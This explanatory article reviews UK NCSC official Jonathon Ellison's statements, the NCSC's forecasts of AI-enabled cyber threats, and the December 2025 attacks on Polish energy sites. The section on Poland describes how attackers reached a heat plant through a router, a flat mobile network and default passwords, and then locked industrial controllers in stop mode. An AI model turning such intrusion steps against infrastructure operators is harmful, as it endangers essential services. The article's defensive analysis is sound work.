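# Jonathon Ellison of the UK National Cyber Security Centre on AI, cyber threats and national resilience

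## Who Jonathon Ellison is and whose views he voices

Jonathon Ellison is Director of National Resilience at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises the country on cyber security and helps organisations through serious attacks. His part of the NCSC works to keep public bodies, companies and essential services running when attackers get in. Between April 2025 and April 2026 he made a handful of public statements, ranging from support for new cyber legislation to a warning that highly capable attackers may bring essential services to a halt. Only the April 2026 warning clearly mentions artificial intelligence, and only briefly. Ellison writes as an official and not as an AI researcher, so his statements make most sense alongside the NCSC's own.

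### What the NCSC does and what it cannot do

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. The NCSC says it helps businesses, the public sector and individuals protect the online services and devices they depend on. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, described the NCSC in written evidence to Parliament as the country's technical authority on cyber security.

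Much of the NCSC's work is advice, including guidance and frameworks such as the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), a set of security outcomes that operators of essential services and their regulators use to judge cyber resilience. It also helps to manage incidents, and dealt with 200 affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it between January and May 2026, according to Computer Weekly (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Senior Execs Falling Short on Cyber-Attack Preparedness, NCSC Warns* (2025) reports that the NCSC counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents across the whole economy in the year to August 2025, 18 of them "highly significant". The two totals cover different things, so comparing them cannot show a trend, but Jarnecki (2025) pointed out that the number of "highly significant" incidents had grown by half in a year.

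The NCSC advises companies but does not make law or regulate them. Ellison set out the division of labour in *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement to strengthen regulation of critical sectors*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) writes the legislative proposals. Regulators in each sector apply the rules, which since 2018 have come mainly from the Network and Information Systems Regulations. The NCSC helps define good security by supplying the CAF, along with audit and certification schemes that regulators can use as evidence, but it does not decide what happens to an operator that falls short.

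Outside observers see this as a constraint. In The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall* (2025), Joseph Jarnecki, a research fellow at the defence think tank RUSI, said that the NCSC has "limited to no policy-making power" and described its efforts as "lots of carrots". He gave the example of makers of internet-connected devices, who kept shipping products with easily guessed default passwords, despite simple and long-standing advice, until the government passed a law against it. New policy comes from ministers. In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), for example, the security minister presented a Cyber Resilience Pledge for companies to sign and promised a National Cyber Action Plan for that summer.

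When Ellison tells an operator to prepare for a severe attack, he is giving expert advice backed by an intelligence agency, but the operator can ignore it unless a regulator or a law requires the same thing.

### Terms that recur in his statements

Critical national infrastructure (CNI) means the systems behind essential services such as energy, water, transport, health and telecommunications. Lists vary a little, and some add finance. Private companies run much of the UK's CNI, which is one reason an advisory body spends so much effort on persuasion.

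Operational technology is the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and valves, as distinct from the office IT that handles email and records. An attack on operational technology can stop a turbine, whereas a company whose office IT is attacked may lose its data or its ability to send invoices.

Equipment of this sort often stays in place for decades, so much of it becomes legacy technology, meaning old hardware or software that is hard to update and that its maker often no longer supports. If the maker has stopped issuing fixes, a known flaw can stay open for years. AI may make such flaws quicker to find and use. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a June 2026 lecture in which the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that attackers will likely be using AI this way at scale across critical national infrastructure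 by 2028.

Resilience, in the NCSC's usage, is the ability to keep delivering a service during a cyber attack and to recover afterwards. A hospital that can treat patients from paper records for a week after its defences fail is resilient in this sense. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook May 2026* (2026), the NCSC has told infrastructure operators that they need plans for running critical services while they recover, because defenders will not prevent every severe attack. In October 2025, Infosecurity Magazine reported, Horne told business leaders, "You must know how to keep going without your IT systems".

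Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. In April 2026 the model that worried the UK government was Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests such models, had found it substantially more capable at cyber offence than anything it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). (techUK is the trade association of the British technology industry.)

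### Ellison's career and remit

Little about Ellison's career is public, and the fullest account comes from two event organisers. One of them, WIG, which brings together people from government and business, hosted an online talk by him. *Webinar with Jonathon Ellison OBE* (WIG, 2025) lists a computer science degree from Lady Margaret Hall, Oxford, and several unnamed senior posts "at the intersection between technology and national security". He sits on the NCSC's board and received an OBE, a national honour, in the Queen's Birthday Honours of 2022.

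*Jonathon Ellison OBE*, a speaker profile by the organisers of the technology conference London Tech Week, adds that he was previously interim Policy Director. The NCSC makes no policy itself, so the post presumably concerned its advice to the departments that do. Neither organiser describes the post or gives dates for any of his appointments.

His remit covers resilience in government, critical national infrastructure and organisations of every size across the economy, and it includes two programmes. The first, Active Cyber Defence, is a group of services with which the NCSC tries to block common attacks in bulk, so that protection does not depend on each person or company spotting the danger. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Threat update Jan Feb 2026* (2026), for example, tells the island's residents about a service in which the NCSC analyses suspicious emails that people forward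 and gets scam websites taken down. The second programme, Future Tech, aims at longer-term resilience by securing the technology that the country's cyber security depends on. London Tech Week does not mention AI in its account of either programme.

Ellison's job title varies, though every version includes national resilience. The NCSC's blog gives it as "Director of National Resilience". London Tech Week's profile uses Director for National Resilience & Strategy at the top and Director for National Resilience and Future Technology a few lines later. Another official, Paul Maddinson, appears as Director of National Resilience and Strategy in the World Economic Forum's *Paul Maddinson*, so Ellison may have succeeded him and the role may then have changed.

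His first name is also spelled two ways. The NCSC uses "Jonathon" above his own writing, which is a good reason to prefer it. techUK uses "Jonathan", and WIG uses both on one page. Anyone searching for his statements needs to try both spellings.

### His public statements by date

The known statements are few enough to list.

- 1 April 2025: a blog on the NCSC website in which Ellison supports the government's planned cyber legislation. He does not mention AI.
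- May 2025: remarks at CYBERUK, the NCSC's annual conference, held that year in Manchester. He said that far too few businesses hold Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate for basic security. Infosecurity Magazine reports nothing from him on AI.
- 14 October 2025: an interview with the same magazine about supply chains and the slow uptake of Cyber Essentials. Again AI does not come up in the published remarks.
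- 2 December 2025: the online talk for WIG, on cooperation between sectors to build resilience. The announcement does not mention AI.
- February 2026: a LinkedIn post after attacks on energy sites in Poland, urging UK operators to act. The account in Okoone's *UK's critical national infrastructure faces a growing cyber threat* opens with sabotage and disruption, and is too slight a source to settle whether he raised AI.
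- 20 April 2026: a blog on severe cyber threat, the NCSC's term for highly capable attackers who intend to shut down operations, damage industrial controls or destroy data. This one does bring in frontier AI, according to Page (2026), in *NCSC sounds resilience warning as cyberattacks threaten real-world disruption*.

Ellison's February post is the hardest to date exactly, but it probably appeared between 30 January and 12 February 2026. Poland's computer emergency team published its report on the attacks on 30 January, according to CTO at NCSC (2026) in the weekly newsletter *CTO at NCSC Summary*. By 12 February, the security writer Graham Cluley had published an article about urgent warnings from UK and US agencies over the same incident.

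On 16 April techUK linked to a blog by "Jonathan Ellison OBE" without giving its title. His blog on severe threat came out four days later, on Monday 20 April, according to Carly Page, writing that day, and *When the NCSC Says Act Now, Boards Should Listen* (Thompson, 2026), a commentary from an IT services company. techUK may have linked to another piece, which could be as old as the April 2025 blog, or its staff may have added the link after the 16th. The dates make another piece more likely but do not prove it. If that piece was new, it adds an entry to Ellison's record, quite possibly one about AI, since techUK's article was about AI-driven attacks and placed his blog beside an NCSC post on frontier AI.

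The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) shows that Ellison was not a witness when the committee heard from a government cyber official and an industry executive on 16 April 2026. He may have given evidence at other sessions or to other committees.

### Why his words count as the NCSC's

A serving official who writes on his agency's website, under his job title, is stating the agency's position. Ellison's wording in the April 2025 blog is consistent with this. He welcomes the legislative proposals as "we" and names the NCSC as endorsing particular measures. He openly quotes his chief executive for his main premise there, that the gap between the threat and the country's defences is widening (Horne, 2024, *NCSC Annual Review launch 2024*). Page also attributes the passage on frontier AI in the April 2026 blog to the NCSC, and names Ellison only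 for the sentences she quotes.

Agreement between Ellison and an NCSC forecast should therefore not count as two experts reaching the same conclusion, because both are much more likely to reflect a single assessment. The NCSC is also not a disinterested commentator, since it publishes warnings partly to make companies act. That does not make the warnings wrong, but it is a reason to look for the evidence behind them.

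Officials have some room to choose what they emphasise. When Infosecurity Magazine asked about the slow uptake of Cyber Essentials, Ellison said that some companies find cyber security overwhelming and that others need more hands-on support. This sounds like a practical judgement from someone who runs the programme. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, goes further and has argued repeatedly that the technology market is broken because it does not reward companies for building secure products. The Record treated a 2025 blog post he wrote on the subject with a colleague as a call for more political attention than the government was giving.

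Others at the NCSC, mainly Horne, say more about AI than Ellison does. At CYBERUK in April 2026, Horne warned that frontier AI was already helping adversaries to find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale, according to The Record. That month he also wrote to the *Financial Times* about the pace of change. In November he launched the NCSC's yearly report with a speech, published as *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (Horne, 2026). He warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026).

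Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, speaks about the threat as it develops. The press release for the NCSC's May 2025 forecast of AI's effect on cyber attacks quoted him as saying that AI "is transforming the cyber threat landscape". A year later he sounded less certain about the future, telling a London audience on 2 June 2026 that, perhaps for the first time in more than three decades of watching the field, he was "not sure 'where next?'", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. Specialists speak as well. In *Securing the age of AI*, Powell interviewed the NCSC's technical director for the security of AI research, whom he names only as Kate, about what AI means for critical national infrastructure and the public sector.

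## What the NCSC forecast in 2024 about AI and cyber attacks, and how the forecast has held up

On 24 January 2024, fourteen months before Ellison's earliest known statement, the NCSC published a forecast of how AI would affect the cyber threat over the next two years. It expected AI to make attackers better at what they already did, especially deceiving people. It also expected the more advanced uses of AI to be limited to well-resourced attackers, mainly states. Attackers do still rely on familiar methods, but AI became good at finding software flaws faster than the NCSC had expected, and the NCSC made that danger central to its later forecasts.

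### How the NCSC states a probability

The NCSC's forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came from a team that combines classified intelligence with material from industry, universities and open sources. The team published its judgements without the supporting evidence, so outsiders can test them only against later events.

The likelihood terms at least have fixed meanings. UK intelligence analysts share a probability yardstick, a scale that ties each phrase to a range.

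| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Some of these terms differ from everyday usage. A "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely than not. "Likely" starts at 55%, so even a good forecaster who uses it will be wrong fairly often, whereas a failed "almost certain" judgement would be a serious error.

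### The argument of January 2024

The NCSC started with what AI could already do. Language models wrote fluent text, which helps with phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files), and summarised data quickly, which helps thieves work out which stolen files are valuable. Writing malware and finding new software flaws were harder, and the NCSC thought these tasks would still need human experts. AI might produce malware that security filters would miss, but only if someone trained it on high-quality examples. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough stored malware to do this training.

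The main judgements followed from that picture.

- **Almost certain:** AI would increase the number of attacks and the harm they did. It would improve reconnaissance (researching a target) and social engineering (manipulating people), and make both harder to detect. Attackers would do more damage by analysing stolen data faster and training AI on it. Towards 2025 and beyond, criminal and commercial markets would make better AI tools available to criminals and states.
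- **Highly likely:** the more sophisticated uses would stay with attackers who had good training data, resources, and expertise in both AI and cyber operations.
- **Likely:** novices, having found it easier to break in, would add to the global ransomware threat.
- **Unlikely:** attackers would achieve the more advanced uses before 2025.

The analysts also said, without giving probabilities, that AI makes cyber attacks easier for novices and that the threat up to 2025 would come from improved versions of existing methods.

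Criminals use ransomware to lock a victim's data and demand payment. The link from AI to ransomware has several steps: AI improves the phishing message, the message gets a criminal into a network, and the criminal or someone who buys the access then uses it for extortion. Any of these steps could fail, which may be why the NCSC went no higher than "likely". In its press release the same day, however, the NCSC said the improved access "will contribute" to the ransomware threat, without the word "likely". Lindy Cameron, then its chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" and said it did not transform the risk in the near term.

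### Who gains, and at which stage of an attack

The most specific part of the forecast is a table of uplift, the capability an attacker gains from AI, for three classes of attacker at five stages of an attack. The stages include lateral movement, which is spreading from the first compromised machine to others on the same network, and exfiltration, which is taking data out.

| Stage | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
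|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, including phishing and password theft | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from low base |
| Tools such as malware and exploits | Uplift a realistic possibility | Minimal | Moderate, from low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The labels, in ascending order, are "minimal", "moderate", "uplift" and "significant uplift", so "moderate" means a smaller gain than "uplift" alone.

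Novices gain most in the social engineering row. A petty criminal whose poor English and spelling make his emails easy to spot can use a language model to send fluent messages, and many more of them. A state intelligence service already employs people who write convincing lures, so AI saves it time but changes less. The novice improves most, but "from low base", and still ends up well behind the intelligence service. The NCSC therefore expected a higher volume of attacks from this group, with more devices and accounts compromised.

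The table is best read as a rough ranking, because parts of it do not match the surrounding text. In the text, the analysts say it is highly likely that only attackers who are already capable will make any limited gain in malware, exploits and lateral movement. Yet the table shows novices making a moderate gain in tools, more than organised criminals do. The analysts also describe the middle group's gains in social engineering and exfiltration as moderate, but the table puts them one step higher.

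### The limits the analysts set

The forecast covered two years, though several judgements refer to 2025 instead. Read literally, "before 2025" left only eleven months.

The analysts also assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, defined as an advanced system with a transformative effect on society. They said this assumption needed regular review because a breakthrough could affect malware and the discovery of zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet. The assumption is hard to check. Unless AI's progress since then counts as a breakthrough, in which case the assumption was wrong, the analysts misjudged what ordinary progress would bring.

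The NCSC's 2024 forecast did not cover attacks on AI systems themselves or the risks of building AI into other systems. The NCSC expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the harm, but gave no figure and said the question needed more work.

### From deceiving people to finding flaws

In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with social engineering. In May 2025 it extended the forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, and judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be in finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

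Once a fix for a flaw is published, attackers can target any system whose owner has not yet installed it. The NCSC said the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. This was highly likely to increase the threat to CNI and its suppliers, particularly where operational technology has weak security. The NCSC also saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed as they were.

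The NCSC saw only a remote chance of everyone having AI for defence by 2027, so it thought a divide would almost certainly open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. In its press release, it instead described a divide between organisations. The difference matters for infrastructure because one company can have systems on both sides of the divide, such as up-to-date office laptops and a pump controller that nobody has updated in fifteen years.

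The analysts changed their other judgements less. They still thought that only highly capable states could realise AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term, and that anyone was unlikely to develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027. But they did not repeat the earlier assumption that there would be no breakthrough, and wrote that "technical surprise is likely". They also added attacks on AI systems to the forecast, judging that AI inside critical infrastructure almost certainly gives attackers more to attack.

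### The 2026 judgements and how likely they are

In his RUSI lecture on 17 June 2026, Horne gave the NCSC's judgement that attackers would be using AI against known flaws in the legacy technology of critical infrastructure by 2028. Accounts of the lecture differ on how likely this is. RUSI's summary uses "will likely" (55–75% on the yardstick), but The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) both quote the phrase "highly likely" (80–90%). The NCSC almost certainly wrote "highly likely", because two reporters quoting the same formal term are better evidence than a loose summary.

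Graeme Stewart of the security company Check Point told Infosecurity Magazine that 2028 was "not a distant horizon but the next product cycle". His company sells defences, which gives him a reason to exaggerate, but if anything he understates the problem for equipment that stays in place for decades.

On 22 June, five days after the lecture, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint warning. They said advanced models were likely to increase the risk to businesses and governments over the coming months, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In the statement, which the NCSC published as *The AI shift in cyber risk*, the agencies' leaders wrote that AI "is rapidly transforming cyber risk". Less than two and a half years earlier, Cameron had said that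 AI did not transform the risk in the near term. The support of four other countries gives the warning some extra weight, but less than four independent studies would, because the agencies share intelligence.

In its Annual Review in November, the NCSC added a forecast that it is highly likely that criminals or states will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026) and *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (The Straits Times, 2026) both use the phrase "highly likely". *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (Burrows, 2026) says only that the UK "will likely" face AI attacks. The NCSC's own headline gave no probability and described the UK as "facing" such attacks within two years. Readers could put the chance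 at 60%, 85% or 100%, depending on which page they read.

In RUSI's account, the June judgement is about attackers exploiting old flaws at scale, so one incident would not settle it. But a single ransomware attack could fulfil the November judgement if investigators agreed that the malware was "AI-powered". That term could mean malware written with AI's help or malware that uses AI as it runs, and the first is much easier to achieve. "By 2028" is also ambiguous, but the NCSC's "within two years" suggests that it means some time in 2028 rather than the start of the year.

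Also in November, the NCSC published a fuller assessment of AI-enabled threats to 2028, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*.

### What happened to the 2024 judgements

The NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, or about four a week. In April 2026, Horne said the rate had held fairly steady since October, although most of the incidents now traced back to foreign governments (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). The gravest category, "highly significant" incidents, grew faster, from about 12 to 18 in a year. HSToday's *UK Cyber Threat Landscape 2025* describes this as the third consecutive annual increase. These numbers are small, but they fit the prediction of greater harm better than the prediction of greater volume.

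They cannot show that AI was the cause. The analysts wrote in 2024 that rising volume, complexity and impact "will indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI, but this is too generous a test. A war or a newly aggressive ransomware gang would push up the same figures. Nor do the 200 or so CNI incidents that Horne reported in June help much, since three-quarters of them appeared to come from state actors, who would be attacking anyway. (RUSI, The Record and Infosecurity Magazine all date those incidents to the twelve months ending in May 2026, so Computer Weekly's period of January to May looks like a mistake.)

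The forecast that AI would improve existing methods of attack has held up. Horne said in November 2026 that the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because AI lets attackers find and use long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale. Even state-linked hackers often broke in through flaws that already had a fix, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC is assessing its own forecast here, but its incident teams are well placed to know whether available fixes had been applied. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's Annual Review, similarly concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

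In 2024 the NCSC did not foresee how much difference scale alone would make. It expected AI to help attackers most with social engineering. For malware and exploits, it expected a minimal or moderate gain for most attackers and saw only a realistic possibility of uplift for highly capable states. By late 2026, Horne said, major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Burrows describes an urgent effort in late October to repair two critical flaws, found with AI's help, in a programming language used by 70% of websites. AI is plainly capable of finding new vulnerabilities, which fits awkwardly with the Annual Review's statement, reported by Burrows, that attackers are more likely to use it to scale up existing techniques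 than to find new flaws.

The NCSC's judgement that only a few attackers would be able to make advanced use of AI is the one that has most clearly become outdated. It had assumed that an attacker who wanted sophisticated help from AI would need data, money and specialists to train a model. By 2026, general-purpose models that AI companies had trained at their own expense could do some of the difficult work. Horne said in June that frontier models were already good at finding long-standing flaws in code, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The AI Security Institute's test results for Mythos in April also suggested that such models could do some of this work.

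The forecast's two years ended in January 2026, about three months before the government's warning about Mythos, so the judgement may well have been right for the whole period it covered. The analysts had also seen a realistic possibility that data, money and expertise would matter less as better models spread. The NCSC made much the same judgement again in May 2025, which is harder to defend. Its view that fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely by 2027 also looks weaker than it did. Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on the NCSC's website in December 2026, is hard to reconcile with "evolutionary not revolutionary".

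This evidence does not show that criminals are now carrying out advanced AI attacks in large numbers. The Institute tested what a model could do, and Martin reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws. States may also have kept their lead, even if other attackers have improved. In 2024 the NCSC thought highly capable states were almost certainly best placed to use AI in advanced operations. The Straits Times reported that in November 2026 Horne called China "best positioned" to use it against British infrastructure.

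Public data cannot settle whether the NCSC's forecasts about phishing, stolen data and ransomware were right. Victims rarely learn whether a model wrote the email that fooled them, and they cannot see how thieves sort through stolen files. Testing the ransomware forecast would require knowing which attacks would have failed without AI. When the NCSC released its 2024 Annual Review, it said criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but it referred back to its own January assessment, not to new evidence. The forecast about the market for AI tools had independent support from the start. According to the NCSC's press release, National Crime Agency analysts had found by January 2024 that criminals were developing their own generative AI and offering it as a service. It is unclear how large that market has become.

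There is more evidence than in 2024 about how far AI used in defence offsets the threat from AI, but the offset still hasn't been measured. Martin describes Project DROMOS, in which the government used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Officials planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. The government has set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents.

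In the Annual Review the NCSC argues that defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own the systems under attack and can monitor and change them. This argument is good for an operator with modern equipment and enough staff, but weaker for one whose control systems no longer receive fixes, since using AI to find flaws is of limited use if the owner cannot repair them. The NCSC also says that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment.

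## Ellison's warning of severe attacks and the part AI plays in it

Ellison's main warning is that highly capable attackers increasingly intend to stop essential services, and the December 2025 attacks on Polish energy sites support him. AI plays a smaller part in his argument. As far as investigators could tell, the attackers in Poland barely used it, and it may matter less to hostile states than to groups that share their aims but lack their skills.

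### What counts as a severe cyber threat

The NCSC defines a severe threat as "a deliberate and highly disruptive or destructive cyber-attack", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Issues Warning Over “Severe” Cyber-Attacks Targeting Critical National Infrastructure*. TechRound, a British technology news site, instead reports the definition as a much greater likelihood of such an attack on UK infrastructure. TechRound's version, which describes a state of alert rather than a single event, fits the NCSC's advice better because the NCSC wants operators to have plans they can switch to when the threat rises. Thompson, summarising Ellison's April blog, uses the term for the attackers.

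The harm is much the same in each version: long shutdowns, damaged industrial controls, or data erased so thoroughly that the victim struggles to recover.

Ransomware gangs also bring organisations to a halt, but they want money, so unlike saboteurs they have a reason to leave recovery possible. TechRadar reports a warning that hacktivists could cause disruption on the scale of the biggest ransomware incidents, with no option to pay a ransom. Spies need the network to keep running so they can keep reading what is on it. Routine attacks, such as mass phishing, catch the easiest targets, and basic precautions stop many of them.

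These distinctions depend on motive, which defenders often cannot see. A spy and a saboteur can break in the same way, and an intruder who is spying in July can turn to sabotage by December, as may have happened in Poland.

### The argument of the April 2026 blog

Page quotes Ellison as saying that "highly capable threat actors are increasing both their intent and their ability" to disrupt organisations of national economic significance. This category is broader than critical national infrastructure and could include a large manufacturer or retailer. Ellison cites "recent high-profile cyber incidents" as evidence, though the published quotations do not name them. He also argues that frontier AI makes attacks faster, larger in scale and easier to carry out. He concludes that organisations must treat severe cyber threat as "a credible and pressing risk".

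None of the published quotations contains the second premise. Page quotes only the words "frontier AI", and in her paraphrase the NCSC warns that such models are starting to lower the barrier to entry, speed up attacks and make them harder to defend against. Thompson, who says he took his descriptions of the threat directly from the blog, writes that frontier AI "risks increasing the speed, scale, and ease of attacks". Digital Watch's *UK NCSC calls for stronger cyber readiness* mentions only speed and scale.

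All three accounts mention speed, so the blog almost certainly does too. Thompson's "risks increasing" describes something that may happen, while Page and Digital Watch describe something already under way. Thompson's wording is probably the closest to the original, because it is the most guarded and reads like official prose. If so, Ellison did not claim that AI was already behind severe attacks.

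His conclusion does not depend on AI either. He bases it on "the escalating intent and capability of cyber threat actors", and AI can increase attackers' capability but cannot give them a motive. The warning depends mostly on the premise about intent and would be only somewhat less urgent without the one about AI.

"Credible and pressing" is also not a term from the probability yardstick, so a company cannot tell whether Ellison thinks the chance of a severe attack in a given year is 1% or 20%. Preparing could be worthwhile at either figure if the damage would be great enough, but the right amount to spend would be very different.

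### The attacks on Poland's energy sites

The best public evidence for the first premise is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team. It describes coordinated attacks on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. The attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. They asked for no ransom, and CERT Polska compared the attacks to arson.

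Each wind or solar farm had a firewall that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. The attackers erased the firewalls' logs, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how they got in. Once inside, they attacked the controllers that the grid operator uses to monitor and command each site. On one common model, they used a default account to upload corrupted software, which made the controller restart endlessly. On another, they ran a command to delete every file.

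The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attackers had enough access to threaten generation too, though CERT Polska concluded that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

The first signs of intrusion at the large heat and power plant dated from between March and May 2025. By late July an intruder had copied the database of the organisation's user accounts and shown particular interest in industrial control systems. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attacker returned at the end of the year, but thought the behaviour was consistent. On 29 December the attacker launched a wiper, malware that destroys data, which began running on more than 100 machines. The plant's security software stopped it using decoy files that raise an alarm when altered. The attacker tried a modified version the same day,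 and the software blocked that too.

The most serious physical effect became public only in August 2026. Poland's prime minister had said in January that attackers had hit two heat and power plants, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026). The second was a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, and CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs what happened there:

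1. From a wind farm they had already broken into, the attackers took over a cellular router.
2. The router gave them access to a private mobile network that the regional grid operator used to reach remote equipment. A configuration error let any device on that network communicate with any other.
3. They found a controller at the plant that still had its default password, and went through it into the plant's operational technology.
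4. They explored for about a week, including on Christmas Day.
5. On 29 December they put several industrial controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down.

At about 7:30 in the morning, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The attackers stayed in the network until after ten. No customer lost heat or electricity. Contractors were working on site that day, so the company first assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. It says in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody had seen attackers use this route before.

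Investigators disagree about who carried out the attack. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in it largely overlapped with those of a group that the technology company Cisco calls Static Tundra. The Hacker News reports that analysts link Static Tundra to the FSB, Russia's security service. It also reports that two security companies, ESET and Dragos, attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group. CERT Polska noted some similarities to the tools of Sandworm, a group that has carried out destructive attacks in Ukraine, but found them too general to say whether Sandworm had taken part.

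Investigators did find one likely use of AI, in a second wiper that the attackers used at the manufacturing company. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of this script. The function that destroys files differed in style from the rest and contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. It overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but this was significantly slower than overwriting the whole file. AI may also have helped the attackers avoid identification, since the script had no distinctive features that could help identify its author.

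CERT Polska reports no sign of AI in the attacks on the energy sites themselves. Some of the activity there was automated, but an ordinary script can reset a list of devices. An attacker who asks a chatbot to explain a controller's manual leaves no trace on the victim's network, so AI may have helped in ways that nobody could detect. Attackers did not need AI to exploit the weaknesses that investigators found, such as default passwords and missing login checks.

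The attacks therefore support Ellison's view of attackers' intent more than his view of their ability. CERT Polska called them a significant escalation, and if Static Tundra was responsible, this was its first publicly described destructive attack. But the attackers stopped a turbine only briefly and failed to wipe the large plant's computers. By the NCSC's definition, the attacks were severe in aim but fell well short of the prolonged shutdown Ellison warns about. They also took place in one country, and Russia may weigh the risks of sabotage in Britain differently.

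### Ellison's response in February

Ellison used the Polish attacks to warn British operators. He wrote on LinkedIn that attacks disrupting everyday essential services "may sound far-fetched, but we know it's not", Infosecurity Magazine reports. He told operators to "act now", according to IT Brief UK's *UK warned over growing cyber threat to key services* (2026). TechRound also quotes him as saying that the threat "is not a static component of our risk calculations", meaning that operators should keep watching it.

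At that point the published investigation described lost communications and a failed wiper, with no interruption to power generation. His claim went a little further than the public evidence. The August findings about the turbine brought the evidence closer to his claim, though no customer had lost service.

The published quotations from the post don't mention AI, and Ellison made his case by pointing to a real attack. The closest reference to AI in TechRound's account of the NCSC's guidance is to "rapid technological advances", alongside geopolitical instability. AI became a premise of his argument two months later, five days after the government wrote to business leaders about the dangers of frontier models.

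### How often states are behind attacks on UK infrastructure

British evidence comes from Horne's June 2026 count of about 200 infrastructure incidents in a year. The NCSC believed that about 75% of them had links to state actors, which is roughly 150, or about three a week. The count also covers what RUSI calls the infrastructure's "supporting ecosystem".

In these figures, states account for most of the infrastructure incidents that reach the NCSC. The Record goes further and reports that hostile states are responsible for three-quarters of the attacks on this infrastructure, but nobody has counted all of those attacks. Operators block some without telling anyone and mistake others for breakdowns, as nearly happened at the Polish plant. The NCSC also belongs to an intelligence agency that watches foreign governments, so it is more likely to learn of a Russian or Chinese intrusion than of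 one by a petty criminal.

Horne's figures also do not separate espionage from attempted sabotage. All 150 state-linked incidents could be spying, which would be little evidence of a growing intent to disrupt. They would still matter, because a state already inside a network can decide later to do damage. The first intruder at the large Polish plant looked like a spy for months. But Ellison's premise is about a trend, which a single year's figure cannot show.

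### Does AI help states or the groups behind them?

The blog's claims about easier and faster attacks mostly repeat the NCSC's January 2024 forecast. That forecast linked AI-written phishing to ransomware, but Ellison connects AI with a different kind of harm, the shutdown of essential services.

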